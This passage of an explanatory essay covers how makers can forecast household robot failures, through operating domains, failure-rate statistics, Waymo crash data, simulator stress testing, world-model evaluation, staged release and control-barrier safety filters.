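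Real robots have also improved. *Where Success Breaks* (2026) tested a policy with a different tablecloth and background, light of 560 lux instead of 980, and randomly placed objects. The policy kept the steps of each job in the right order and succeeded in places that its 50 real demonstrations had not covered. *MESA* (2026) found that policies built on vision-language models follow instructions well, but new positions and unfamiliar objects still lower their success.

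The strongest evidence comes from Ai and colleagues at the company Physical Intelligence. They tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from its training data. They gave it sequences of three to six instructions, and it followed most of them. It also folded a T-shirt with a pair of heavy industrial arms it had never used for laundry, about as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts with those arms.

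One of their tests checked whether a robot could go against habits like those that Fei and colleagues found. In the training data, robots always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When the researchers asked for the reverse, π0.7 did much better than the company's earlier models. A policy trained on enough varied data can evidently learn to follow an instruction that goes against its habits.

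This progress makes it harder for a forecaster to tell how much a test differs from the training data. If a policy has learned from 50 demonstrations, a person can watch them all in an afternoon and see what is missing. But Ai and colleagues write that the breadth of their data makes it difficult to quantify how new a test instruction is. A good result in an unfamiliar kitchen might mean that the policy can handle any kitchen, or that its training data included several similar ones.

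*Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs* (2026) judges how far a test departs from the training data by comparing it with the closest demonstrations. A test is *in-distribution* if some demonstration matches it in both appearance and movement. It requires *visual generalisation* if the scene looks new but the movements from a demonstration would still work, and *behavioural generalisation* if the robot needs movements that no matching demonstration contains. Picking up a toy from a new carpet requires visual generalisation, but retrieving one wedged under a radiator probably requires behavioural generalisation, so a maker should not count success on the carpet as evidence of how the robot will act at the radiator.

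### Predicting the direction of a mistake

Predicting that a policy will do worse in a new situation is easier than predicting what it will do. Hwang, Seo and Won (2026), in *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints*, changed robots' grippers in simulation and measured how much the wrist camera's images changed. They could then rank the visual risk before the robot moved. The ranking missed failures caused by the new gripper's physics, such as a different grip, because these do not show in an image. Even where the measurement works, it indicates how large the risk is but not how the robot will fail.

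The direction is still sometimes predictable. When a scene looks familiar and the recordings nearly always show the same action in it, that action is the best guess, even if the instruction or the objects have changed. The soup, the object in the target's old place and the empty gripper all fit this pattern. A forecaster can use it without understanding the network. For example, if the toy box stood beside the sofa in every recording and an owner puts the dog's basket there instead, the robot may well drop toys into the basket, even when the dog is in it.

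Geometry can also determine the direction of a robot's error. Hwang and colleagues rotated the robot's base by 15 degrees, which turned all its movements by the same angle. An arm that moves 40 cm without correcting itself would end up about 10 cm to one side. They measured the rotation with six trial movements and corrected the commands without any new training. The four policies they tested succeeded in 18 to 74 of 120 attempts before the correction and in 87 to 114 after it.

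It is hard to predict which mistake a robot will make when there is neither a strong habit nor a simple geometric cause behind it. Someone who knew that Xiaomi-Robotics-1 sometimes confuses targets could have predicted that it might turn the wrong knob, but probably not which one. Habit also becomes a less reliable guide as robots get better at following language, since a policy that can put dishes in the rubbish when asked no longer has a single most likely action. In such cases it is safer to list every object within reach that the robot might confuse with the target, and consider what would happen after each mistake.

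### Writing an operating domain

The *operating domain* is the set of places, conditions and tasks for which the maker says the robot is fit. It replaces the phrase "normal operational conditions" with statements that somebody can check. "Suitable for family homes" is too vague to help an owner decide whether a dim hallway with a glossy floor counts. A maker can write a more useful description as follows.

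1. Describe each task by how the scene may look at the start and what must be true at the end. Include the kinds of instruction that the owner may give.
2. Give each condition a range in units, such as lux, degrees or grams, and include only the range that tests have covered. Tests at 300 and 900 lux are weak evidence about 50.
3. Cover the robot itself. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) provides a useful checklist, since it varies eleven properties of the hardware, including how the camera is mounted, its calibration to the arm, the control rate, the table height and the gripper pads. It found that training on altered images gave no protection against faults that leave the images unchanged.
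4. Record the exact software and settings. Hwang and colleagues found that two undocumented settings together changed one policy's success rate by 20 percentage points.
5. Mark whether the evidence for each condition is in-distribution, visual or behavioural, and whether it comes from a simulator or a real robot.
6. Look for habits. Swap the target, leave out the instruction, put another object in the usual place and close a box that is usually open. Note what the robot does, as well as whether it succeeds.
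7. Test the conditions that are likely to occur together, such as evening light and a crowded floor.
8. For every assumption, name the person or device that will check it, and describe what the robot will probably do if it is false. Software that detects unfamiliar situations can do some of the checking, but it needs tests of its own.

Part of the result for the tidying robot might look like this, with invented figures.

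| Assumption | Tested range | Who or what checks it | If it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light at floor level | 100 to 1,000 lux | Light sensor | Robot returns to its dock |
| Camera angle | Within 2° of the factory setting | Printed marker at the dock | Robot refuses to start |
| Toy box | Open, in the place shown at setup | Owner | Toys land on whatever is there |
| Small objects on the floor | Toys and clothes | Nobody, reliably | Robot may put away keys, tablets or a hamster |

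The assumption in the last row will certainly fail in some homes, and a warning in the manual will not prevent that. The maker could have the robot leave any object it has not handled before until the owner approves it, but this relies on the same policy to recognise that the object is new. Replacing the deep box with an open tray would let the owner see at a glance what the robot had picked up, without relying on recognition.

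## Testing for failure rates and unknown failures before release

An operating domain defines where a robot is fit to work, but not how often it will fail there. Makers can often estimate this failure rate well, even if they cannot predict individual movements.

### Why totals are easier to predict than single actions

Suppose a fleet of tidying robots does 50,000 tasks a day and each task has a 1% chance of failure. The expected total is 500 failures a day. If the tasks are independent, the standard deviation is √(50,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 22, so the total will be between about 456 and 544 on nineteen days out of twenty. The total is much easier to predict than any single failure. An owner whose robot does ten tasks a day will see no failures on about nine days out of ten, but cannot tell in advance which days will have failures.

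Relative to the expected number of failures, the range narrows with the square root of the number of tasks. The forecast for a fleet that did only 500 tasks a day would be much less precise, at 5 failures, give or take 4.

Independence matters even more for a fleet than for one robot, because robots that run the same weights can fail together. If thousands of children get the same new toy for Christmas and the robots cannot grip it, the number of failures that day will be far outside the predicted range. A faulty update has the same effect.

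### What a clean test run proves

Before release, the maker doesn't know the failure rate and has to infer it from tests. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, known as the 95% upper bound.

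If a robot completes 300 trials without failing, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1%. A robot that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 trials in only about one in twenty such tests. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 300 trials can't show that. At 50,000 tasks a day, a robot that passed every trial could still fail up to 500 times a day.

To support a claim of one failure in a million tasks, the maker needs three million trials without a failure. If each trial takes a minute, that is 50,000 hours of testing, which would take one robot nearly six years of continuous operation, or 100 robots three weeks. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million trials, and a second raises it to 6.3 million. If engineers change the policy to correct a failure, strictly speaking, the count starts again.

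The formula is for independent trials, so it overstates the evidence from repeated trials in the same room. Suppose the 300 trials consist of 30 in each of ten homes, and the robot's success depends mainly on the home. The maker then has closer to ten independent trials than 300. With so few, the exact formula is better than the rule of three, and it gives an upper bound of 26% on the share of homes where the robot fails.

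### Failures of a kind nobody has seen

A failure rate covers all failures together, but a maker also wants to know whether the tests have revealed every kind. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed an estimate for this sort of problem during their wartime codebreaking, and Good published it in 1953. In the *Good–Turing estimate*, the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is roughly

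(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of failures observed)

Suppose the maker of the tidying robot has a log of 200 failures. Most are familiar, such as dropped cups and wheels stuck on a rug, but 12 kinds appear only once, including a curtain cord wound round a wheel. The estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is 12 ÷ 200, or 6%.

This works because, if the failures occurred in random order, the 200th is equally likely to be any of the failures in the log. Twelve of the 200 are the only failure of their kind, so the 200th had a 6% chance of being a new kind when it happened. The chance for the 201st should be about the same.

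If the fleet has 500 failures a day, about 30 will be of kinds not in the log. Several of those 30 may be of the same kind.

The estimate depends on some strong assumptions:

- The failures are independent and come from the same mixture as future failures. New kinds of home or an update to the policy can change the mixture.
- People notice and record every kind of failure. They will notice a smashed glass, but may never find out that the robot put a passport in the toy box.
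- The engineers decide what counts as a kind before they look at the log. If they treat dropped cups and dropped mugs as different kinds, they will find more one-offs. If they describe every failure in enough detail, all 200 will be one-offs and the estimate will be 100%.

The sample also limits the estimate's accuracy. If nine other kinds of failure appear exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 1% to 11%. The estimate also does not distinguish a harmless new failure from a deadly one. A maker can apply it separately to serious failures, but will usually have few of those to count.

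### What robotaxis show about stable rates

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how many miles of test driving it would take to show that self-driving cars are as safe as human drivers. The death rate on American roads was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate was no higher, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove safety before release.

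By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost the distance required by the first calculation. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, so the rate of deaths is still hard to establish. Injuries are common enough to measure, and the table gives the number of crashes with a reported injury per million miles, whoever was at fault.

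| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

The comparison group is human drivers of passenger vehicles in the same cities, on the kinds of road Waymo used, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts the figures for human drivers to account for the districts where its cars drive most, and for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

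Waymo's reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers has been stable overall. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a study of Waymo's first 7.1 million miles that found 80% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers. Waymo put the reduction at 82% after 170 million miles and again after 271 million. The later totals include the earlier miles, which makes the reduction look steadier than it is. But for the figure to stay at 82%, the reduction over the last 100 million miles must also have been close to 82%.

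Estimates for rarer events are less certain. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than expected for human drivers, a 95% reduction. This implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. With so few crashes, chance could have affected the result considerably, and the data are consistent with a long-run reduction anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

The company calculated these figures itself, but an independent study supports those on injuries. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places, and found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). They had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, or 1.28 per million miles against 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis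 crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Such crashes were 76% less frequent in Phoenix and 35% less frequent in San Francisco, but 4% more frequent in Austin, where the sample was small.

The difference between Waymo's cars and human drivers also varies by type of crash. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections over the same distance, while its cars had 15. For rear-end crashes, the figures are 169 and 88. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, so someone forecasting the next hundred could expect a similar share, without knowing where any of them would happen.

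A forecaster can't apply these rates to another company's cars. IIHS couldn't calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their mileage. Waymo's software also changed over the years, so its figures cover a series of versions. A steady rate doesn't rule out bizarre incidents, such as the one in 2023 when a robotaxi from another company, Cruise, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street.

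### Searching for failures in a simulator

Most makers cannot drive 271 million miles before release. They can save time by searching for failures instead of waiting for them.

*Adaptive stress testing* treats this as a game against the robot. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, to find simulated encounters in which a new warning system for aircraft failed to keep two planes apart. For the tidying robot, the procedure would go like this:

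1. Engineers define a failure, such as the robot hitting a child at more than 0.3 m/s.
2. They list the disturbances that the search program may introduce at each step, such as sensor noise, a slippery patch or a change in the child's direction, and give each a probability.
3. The program runs the simulator many times. It scores each run by how close the robot came to failing and how probable the disturbances were.
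4. By trial and error, the program learns to choose disturbances that cause failures, and looks for the most probable sequence that does so.

The probabilities keep the search from producing absurd accidents. Suppose the robot hits the child if its camera goes blank for 20 steps in a row, and the camera has a 1% chance of going blank at each step. That sequence has a probability of 1 in 10⁴⁰. If two sudden turns by the child, each with a probability of 5%, also lead to a collision, the program will report those instead, because their combined probability is much higher, at 1 in 400.

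The search produces an example of a failure but doesn't predict how often it will happen, so there is no rate to compare with real trials. Engineers still have to judge whether the example is realistic. They can stage some examples with a dummy, but others, such as a near miss between two airliners, are too dangerous to stage. The search also can't find a failure that the engineers did not define or that requires something the simulator lacks. For example, it can't find that a curtain cord could wind round a wheel if the simulated home has no curtain cords.

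Scenario search can produce a failure rate if the engineers correct for having made dangerous events more common. Suppose a child steps in front of the robot once in 10,000 real trips down the hall. The engineers make this happen in half of 1,000 simulated trips, and the robot hits the child in 100 of them. They have made the event 5,000 times as common, so each collision counts as 1/5,000 of a collision. The estimate is 100 ÷ 5,000 ÷ 1,000, or one collision in 50,000 trips. Ordinary simulation would need about 50,000 trips to produce a single collision. This technique, *importance sampling*, saves a great deal of computing but relies on the figure of once in 10,000. If real children step out ten times as often, the true collision rate is ten times the estimate.

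*TeraSim* (2025) describes a search for unknown dangerous events in simulated traffic. In about 6,000 test runs, the planning program of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. The planner received the exact positions of all surrounding objects and the true state of the traffic lights, so the test could not reveal crashes caused by misreading a camera image. The test also involved no real car. The estimate is good evidence that the planner had serious faults in that simulator, but weak evidence that a car on the road would crash every 240 miles.

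### Predicting failures from edited photographs

Building a realistic simulator for a robot that relies on cameras can take months. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, avoid this by editing photographs. Red teaming means looking for weaknesses in one's own system as an adversary would. The method, developed at Google DeepMind, works as follows:

1. Choose a change to test, such as blue light or a person standing near the table.
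2. Ask an image-editing model to make that change in photographs taken at the start of normal runs. A vision-language model discards edits that don't match the request.
3. Feed each edited picture to the policy, and measure how far the policy's internal numbers are from those for the most similar training pictures.
4. Flag the picture as abnormal if the distance exceeds a threshold. The threshold is set so that the share of unedited pictures flagged matches the known failure rate. For a policy that normally succeeds 65% of the time, it flags about 35%.
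5. Predict the success rate under the change as 1 minus the share of edited pictures flagged.

The team then checked the predictions in more than 500 trials with a real robot arm, covering twelve changes and two policies. Changing the table's height cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to 10%, while a person standing close by made little difference. The method correctly predicted that the height would matter much more. Someone guessing from the training data, in which objects lay all over the table, might have expected the policy to cope with a table a few centimetres higher or lower.

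On average, the predicted success rates were 10 percentage points off for one policy and 19 for the other. The predicted ranking of the twelve changes from most to least harmful correlated with the real ranking at 0.8 for the first policy and 0.7 for the second, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Majumdar and colleagues say that chance would produce an error of roughly 19 points with about 20 real trials per change. That seems generous, because chance would account for an average error of no more than about 10 points. The first policy's predictions were therefore about as good as the test could show, but the second's were noticeably worse.

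The forecasts were still useful. The team recorded about an hour of new demonstrations for each of the three changes with the worst predicted performance. Further training on these demonstrations raised the success rate under those changes two- to sevenfold. It also helped with colours of light and background that the new demonstrations did not cover.

The method can't detect anything that doesn't show in a photograph, such as a cup being heavier than it looks. It uses only the first picture of a run, so it also misses problems that develop later. Edits that change the lighting leave the shadows unchanged, and an added object may have a different shape in each camera's view. People still have to think of the changes to test. A low predicted success rate doesn't show what the robot will do when it fails.

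### Testing a policy inside a learned world model

Engineers can predict what a robot will do by letting its policy act in generated video. The video comes from a *world model*, a network that takes camera images and the robot's next movements and generates the images that should follow. The policy receives a real starting image and outputs a sequence of movements. The world model generates the next images, the policy responds to those, and this repeats until time runs out. A person or a vision-language model then watches the video and judges whether the robot succeeded.

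Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) compared a world model's forecasts with more than 1,600 real trials of a two-armed robot, using eight versions of a policy on five tasks. The world model ranked the versions accurately, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. It also correctly predicted that performance would suffer most from an unfamiliar object to pick up, less from a new background, and least from stray toys. In one video, the policy was supposed to pick up a pink brush but reached for a more familiar banana.

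The team also used the world model to look for dangerous behaviour that would be risky to provoke. It added hazards to pictures of the scene and ran the policy in the generated video. When the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!", the gripper touched a person's hand on its way to the block. When told to close a laptop, the policy closed it on a pair of scissors lying on the keyboard. The team then set up these scenes with real props, and the robot behaved as predicted. These cases show that the method can find real hazards, but not how many it misses.

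Later systems are faster and agree even better with real rankings. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran eight policies through 4,186 generated episodes, which took about 100 hours on a single graphics processor. The scores correlated at 0.989 with those on a leaderboard based on real trials. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies. In that test, the world model was given each policy's sequence of movements and predicted the result, so the policies did not react to the generated images.

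A high correlation doesn't mean that the predicted rates are right. If three policies really succeed 60%, 75% and 90% of the time and a world model predicts 30%, 45% and 60%, the correlation is a perfect 1, but every prediction is 30 percentage points too low. The model would help a manufacturer choose the best policy, but not estimate how many customers will complain.

The errors can go in either direction. The Veo simulator underestimated performance, but *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found slightly higher scores in its simulator than in reality. Both world models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also made the tasks easier, though the comparison is rough because it used only five real runs per task and policy. *PlayWorld* (2026) found that world models sometimes invent successes, which can put a predicted rate far from the real one.

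The size of the error can also depend on the policy. *PrimeSim* (2026) compared two world models with a conventional physics simulator, using eight policies. One model stayed within 7 percentage points of the simulator for every policy. The other underrated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points, which is particularly unhelpful to a maker choosing between good candidates. Even the first model's result shows only that it agrees with another simulator.

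Some apparent failures are caused by errors in the world model rather than by the policy. A cup may vanish from the gripper halfway to the tray, or a new object may appear. Jeon and colleagues reduce the effect by giving the policy points for any progress it made before the error. Their system still has difficulty with tasks that involve prolonged contact between the robot and an object. The Veo tests lasted only eight seconds each, which is too short for most household jobs.

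These faults limit what a world model can reveal about rare events. Suppose a policy crushes a hand once in 10,000 runs, and the world model wrongly shows a crushed hand once in 500. In 10,000 generated runs, it will produce about 20 false alarms and one real one. Someone has to check all 21 with props, and the count can't support any claim about the true rate. It is worse if the world model tends to generate a harmless ending when the policy would crush a hand, because nobody will know there is anything to check.

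### The gap between simulation and reality

All these methods replace some part of the world with a model, so a forecast can be no better than the model's match to what it replaces. Past agreement between forecasts and real results helps, but *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that this agreement depends on which policies were compared. A simulator adjusted to familiar policies may give wrong forecasts for one that gets into new situations or exploits a fault in the simulation.

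The same problem arises with new scenes. Jeon and colleagues edited their starting pictures to show places such as a spacecraft, a mine tunnel and an operating room, and found a correlation of 0.970 with the leaderboard. Because the leaderboard comes from ordinary surroundings, this shows that the policies ranked in roughly the same order in the generated scenes as in ordinary ones. They did not test the robots in a real mine, so we don't know whether the order would hold there.

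A maker can correct some of the error in a simulated success rate with paired trials, in which the robot attempts the same scene in reality and in simulation. Suppose the tidying robot succeeds in 80 of 100 real scenes but 70 of the simulated copies. If it then succeeds in 68% of 5,000 further simulated scenes, the maker can add the 10-point difference and estimate a real success rate of 78%.

Adding simulated runs may improve precision only slightly. Suppose reality and simulation disagreed in 14 of the 100 pairs, with the robot succeeding only in reality in 12 and only in simulation in 2. The corrected estimate would then be uncertain by about 7 points either way. The 100 real trials alone would have given 80%, uncertain by about 8 points, so the 5,000 simulated runs add little. They help more if the simulator gets nearly every individual scene right, which is much harder than getting the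 average right. The correction also holds only for scenes like those in the 100 pairs.

### Release as an experiment

Schiaffonati (2022), in *Explorative Experiments*, argues that makers often have to try an autonomous robot in the field to learn exactly how it behaves. In her example, a team of robots searches a building for victims after a gas leak. The robots can have long-range sensors and move slowly, or short-range sensors and move fast, and nobody can work out beforehand which is better for that building. Simulation is of limited help because it is often unclear why a simulated result holds in the real world, and moving from the laboratory to the outside world causes similar difficulties.

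She calls such trials *explorative experiments*. They test whether a machine does its job in surroundings that nobody fully controls, and the experimenter is often the machine's designer. An ordinary scientific experiment instead tests a theory under conditions that the experimenter controls. On this view, introducing autonomous robots into everyday use is itself an experiment, and makers should run it as one.

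Schiaffonati also holds that the uncertainty is too severe to express in probabilities. This is persuasive for rescue robots, since each disaster is different and there may never be a stable rate to measure. It is less convincing for machines that do similar work every day in similar places. Waymo's injury rate was uncertain before its cars carried passengers, but after hundreds of millions of miles it is well measured. The difficulty is in gaining enough experience to measure the rate without hurting too many people.

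For this she draws on sixteen conditions set out by the philosopher Ibo van de Poel. Experimenters should first use every other reasonable way of learning about the risks. They should then monitor the experiment, be able and willing to stop it, contain the risks, and scale it up deliberately. The people affected should know about the experiment, have some influence over it, and be able to withdraw.

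Staged release follows the same logic. Waymo first drives a new type of vehicle with a specialist on board. In a new city, its first rides without a specialist are for employees only. In Houston, it then admitted more than 100,000 people from a waiting list between February and August 2026 before opening the service to everybody.

The table uses the rule of three to show the benefit of this. The tidying robot completes each stage without a serious failure, and the maker then runs the next stage at ten times the size.

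| Stage | Clean tasks | Highest plausible failure rate | Tasks in the next stage | Failures expected there at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 300 | 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 30 |
| Employees' homes | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 30 |
| Volunteers' homes | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 30 |

The last column stays the same because it is always three times the growth factor. If 30 serious failures would be too many, the maker can instead double the number of tasks at each step, which lowers the figure to 6, but getting from 300 tasks to 300,000 then takes ten steps instead of three. A maker who went straight from the laboratory to 300,000 tasks would risk up to 3,000 failures.

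The calculation assumes that each stage resembles the next, which is least true when the robots move from the laboratory into homes. The maker therefore has most to learn in the first days of a new stage and should be ready to stop then. Someone also has to notice the failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes software that monitors a running policy and raises an alarm if its behaviour becomes inconsistent or the task stops progressing, without needing examples of earlier failures. A robot that smoothly puts a passport in the toy box may not trigger the alarm, so the maker would also need to ask the volunteers whether anything has gone missing.

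## Forecasting the next few seconds of motion

Exact motion is the hardest of the four levels to predict, and a well-measured failure rate doesn't help somebody in the room judge where the robot's arm will be in two seconds. The first fraction of a second is easy for anyone with access to the robot's software, because the policy issues its movements in chunks and the computer stores the next few commands before the motors carry them out. A program can look those commands up instead of predicting them. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which a chunk lasted 400 milliseconds in one simulator and 120 milliseconds on a real arm.

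Once the chunk ends, the forecaster has to predict what the cameras will show next and how the policy will respond to it.

### Where the errors come from

Sensor readings are slightly inaccurate. If the tidying robot's estimate of its heading is off by one degree, the robot will be 1.7 cm to the side of its forecast position after travelling 1 m and 5 cm after 3 m.

Many policies also start each chunk from random numbers. A forecaster can run the policy many times on the same picture and find, for example, that the robot would go left round the chair in 70 runs out of 100, but this takes a lot of computing. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, found that methods using 32 samples per step were too slow to run alongside the robots they tested. They also point out that extra delay can disturb the robot's control and push it into unfamiliar situations. A forecasting program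 that slows the policy down can therefore change the robot's behaviour.

People near a robot make its motion harder to forecast. A toddler who runs at 1.5 m/s and can turn at any moment may be anywhere within 3 m of the starting point after two seconds. If the robot responds to the toddler, forecasting the robot's path requires forecasting the toddler's.

Contact also makes motion hard to forecast, because a tiny difference can change what happens next. If a fingertip comes down 1 mm inside the rim of a cup, the gripper picks the cup up, but if it lands 1 mm outside, it may knock the cup over, and the cup may roll in any direction.

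### Collisions magnify errors and feedback shrinks them

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, calculates how fast collisions magnify an error. In its model, a ball bounces without friction between three round posts, each with a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between posts is 5 cm.

Suppose the ball is off its intended line by a small distance b. It then hits the post at a slightly different point, where the surface is tilted by at least b ÷ R more or less than intended. Reflection doubles the difference in angle, so the ball leaves in a direction that is wrong by 2b ÷ R. By the time it has crossed the gap, the error has grown to at least

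(2L / R) × b

With these measurements, 2L ÷ R is 5, so each collision multiplies the error by at least five. In twelve collisions, an error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ m, grows by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a post, so the ball may miss the next one. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from placing the ball more precisely than to within an atom's width, so no amount of intelligence or computing power can extend the forecast much beyond twelve collisions.

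A robot's sensors are far less precise than that. If the initial error were 1 mm, the ball's position would be uncertain by 2.5 cm after two collisions. A forecast of where a dropped toy will end up after bouncing off a table leg and a wall is therefore nearly useless.

A robot's own motion is usually much more predictable than a pinball's, because the robot measures its position many times a second and steers back towards its target, while nothing corrects a pinball between bounces. Suppose the gripper starts 5 cm from its forecast position. Every tenth of a second, the controller removes a fifth of the remaining error, while sensor noise and friction add at most 2 mm. The error can't settle above 1 cm, because at that distance the controller removes 2 mm each time, which is the most that noise and friction can add. After two seconds the error is at most about 1.05 cm, whatever path the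 gripper took.

Heninger notes that professional pinball players avoid the chaotic part of the board. They catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp that returns it to them. Robot designers can similarly avoid chaotic motion by giving a gripper wide, soft fingers that close slowly around a cup and can grasp it even if it is a centimetre out of place.

Feedback doesn't shrink every error. If the policy is almost equally likely to go left or right round a chair, a small difference in the picture can send the robot either way, and each later correction keeps it on the side it took. The forecaster may then be able to predict with confidence that the robot will reach the toy box, but not which side of the chair to keep clear.

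### Proving where the robot can go

Engineers can use *reachable-set analysis* to calculate a region that contains every path the robot could take, instead of predicting a single path. If that region doesn't touch a toddler, the robot can't either, as long as the assumptions behind the calculation hold.

Suppose a very small neural network controls the tidying robot's speed as it approaches a wall. Every half second, it reads the distance d in metres and sets the speed to

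v = max(0, d − 0.3) − max(0, d − 1.3)

The network has two neurons, one for each "max". It starts slowing the robot 1.3 m from the wall and stops it at 0.3 m. The robot starts between 1.0 and 1.1 m from the wall, and wheel slip can shift it by up to 2 cm in each half second. The engineers want to prove that the robot stays at least 0.2 m from the wall for 1.5 seconds.

1. Feed the whole range of distances through the network. The first neuron gives 0.7 to 0.8 and the second gives 0, so the speed is between 0.7 and 0.8 m/s.
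2. Move the robot. In half a second it covers 0.35 to 0.40 m, give or take 2 cm for slip.
3. Combine the extremes. The nearest possible position is 1.0 − 0.40 − 0.02 = 0.58 m, and the furthest is 1.1 − 0.35 + 0.02 = 0.77 m.
4. Use this new range as the starting point for the next half second.

The calculated range has nearly doubled, from 10 cm to 19 cm, although the network brings the starting points closer together. The calculation pairs the nearest starting position with the highest speed, but the network outputs its highest speed only at the furthest position. A better method keeps track of how speed depends on position. For these distances the new position is d − 0.5 × (d − 0.3), or 0.5d + 0.15, so each step halves the difference between any two positions.

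| Time | Distance, treating position and speed separately | Distance, keeping them connected |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 to 1.10 m | 1.00 to 1.10 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.58 to 0.77 m | 0.63 to 0.72 m |
| 1.0 s | 0.32 to 0.65 m | 0.44 to 0.53 m |
| 1.5 s | 0.13 to 0.66 m | 0.35 to 0.44 m |

Both methods give correct ranges, in that each contains every position the robot can really reach. The first range includes 0.13 m, so it doesn't prove that the robot is safe. The second is tight enough to prove it with a comfortable margin.

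The proof assumes that the starting range and the equation for the robot's movement are right, that slip never exceeds 2 cm per step, and that the network receives the true distance. A policy that works from camera images receives pixels instead, so engineers would need a mathematical description of every picture the camera might produce in a living room. Some researchers replace the camera with a small image-generating network, but the proof then covers only the images that network can generate.

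Size is the other obstacle. The standard test problems in this field have up to about a dozen state variables, such as the position, angles and speeds of a small drone, and their controllers have tens or hundreds of neurons. Other programs can prove properties of networks with millions of weights, but only for a single pass through the network, not for repeated passes in which each movement affects the next input. Nobody has a useful proof of this kind for a vision-language-action model with billions of weights that works from camera images in an ordinary home.

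### A filter between the policy and the motors

Engineers can check each command just before it reaches the motors instead of analysing the policy. A *safety filter* passes on safe commands unchanged and replaces each unsafe one with the nearest safe command.

One common design uses a function h of the robot's state x, which includes its position and speed. The function is zero or positive where the robot is safe, and negative where it is not. If u is the command and the robot moves according to dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, the filter accepts u only if

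∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −γ h(x)

The left side is the rate at which h changes under that command, and γ is a positive number that the designer chooses. The command may reduce h quickly when h is large, but the permitted rate of decrease shrinks as h approaches zero, and at zero h may not fall at all. A robot that starts in the safe region therefore stays there. The function h is a *control barrier function* if, in every safe state, the motors can carry out at least one command that satisfies the inequality.

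For the tidying robot, let d be the distance to an obstacle straight ahead, v the speed and u the acceleration, with negative values for braking. The brakes can slow the robot by 2 m/s every second, so it needs v² ÷ 4 metres to stop. Engineers also allow 0.2 m for the distance it covers at top speed before the brakes act. This gives

h = d − 0.2 − v²/4

Differentiating gives dh/dt = −v − vu/2. With γ set to 1 per second, the inequality becomes

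u ≤ 2h/v − 2

The table gives the result for a robot moving at 1 m/s.

| Distance to obstacle | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.20 m | 1.75 | 1.5 m/s² |
| 1.45 m | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.20 m | 0.75 | −0.5 m/s² |
| 0.70 m | 0.25 | −1.5 m/s² |
| 0.45 m | 0 | −2 m/s² |

At 2.2 m the policy can still accelerate the robot if the motors allow it. From 1.45 m onwards the robot may no longer accelerate, and the filter gradually slows it. At 0.45 m the filter allows only full braking. Full braking satisfies the inequality whenever h is zero or positive, so the filter always has an acceptable command.

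The filter's calculation doesn't involve the policy's weights, so it works equally well whether the policy has two neurons or seven billion. Researchers have used such filters on cars, drones, walking robots and arms with seven joints. The hard part is finding h. For a complicated body, a simple formula may require more braking or turning than the motors can deliver. Engineers can check every state on a grid, but with six state variables and 100 grid points for each, there are a trillion states. Grid checks become impractical at about that size, so for larger systems engineers use simplified models or train a neural network to represent h, and the network then needs its own proof.

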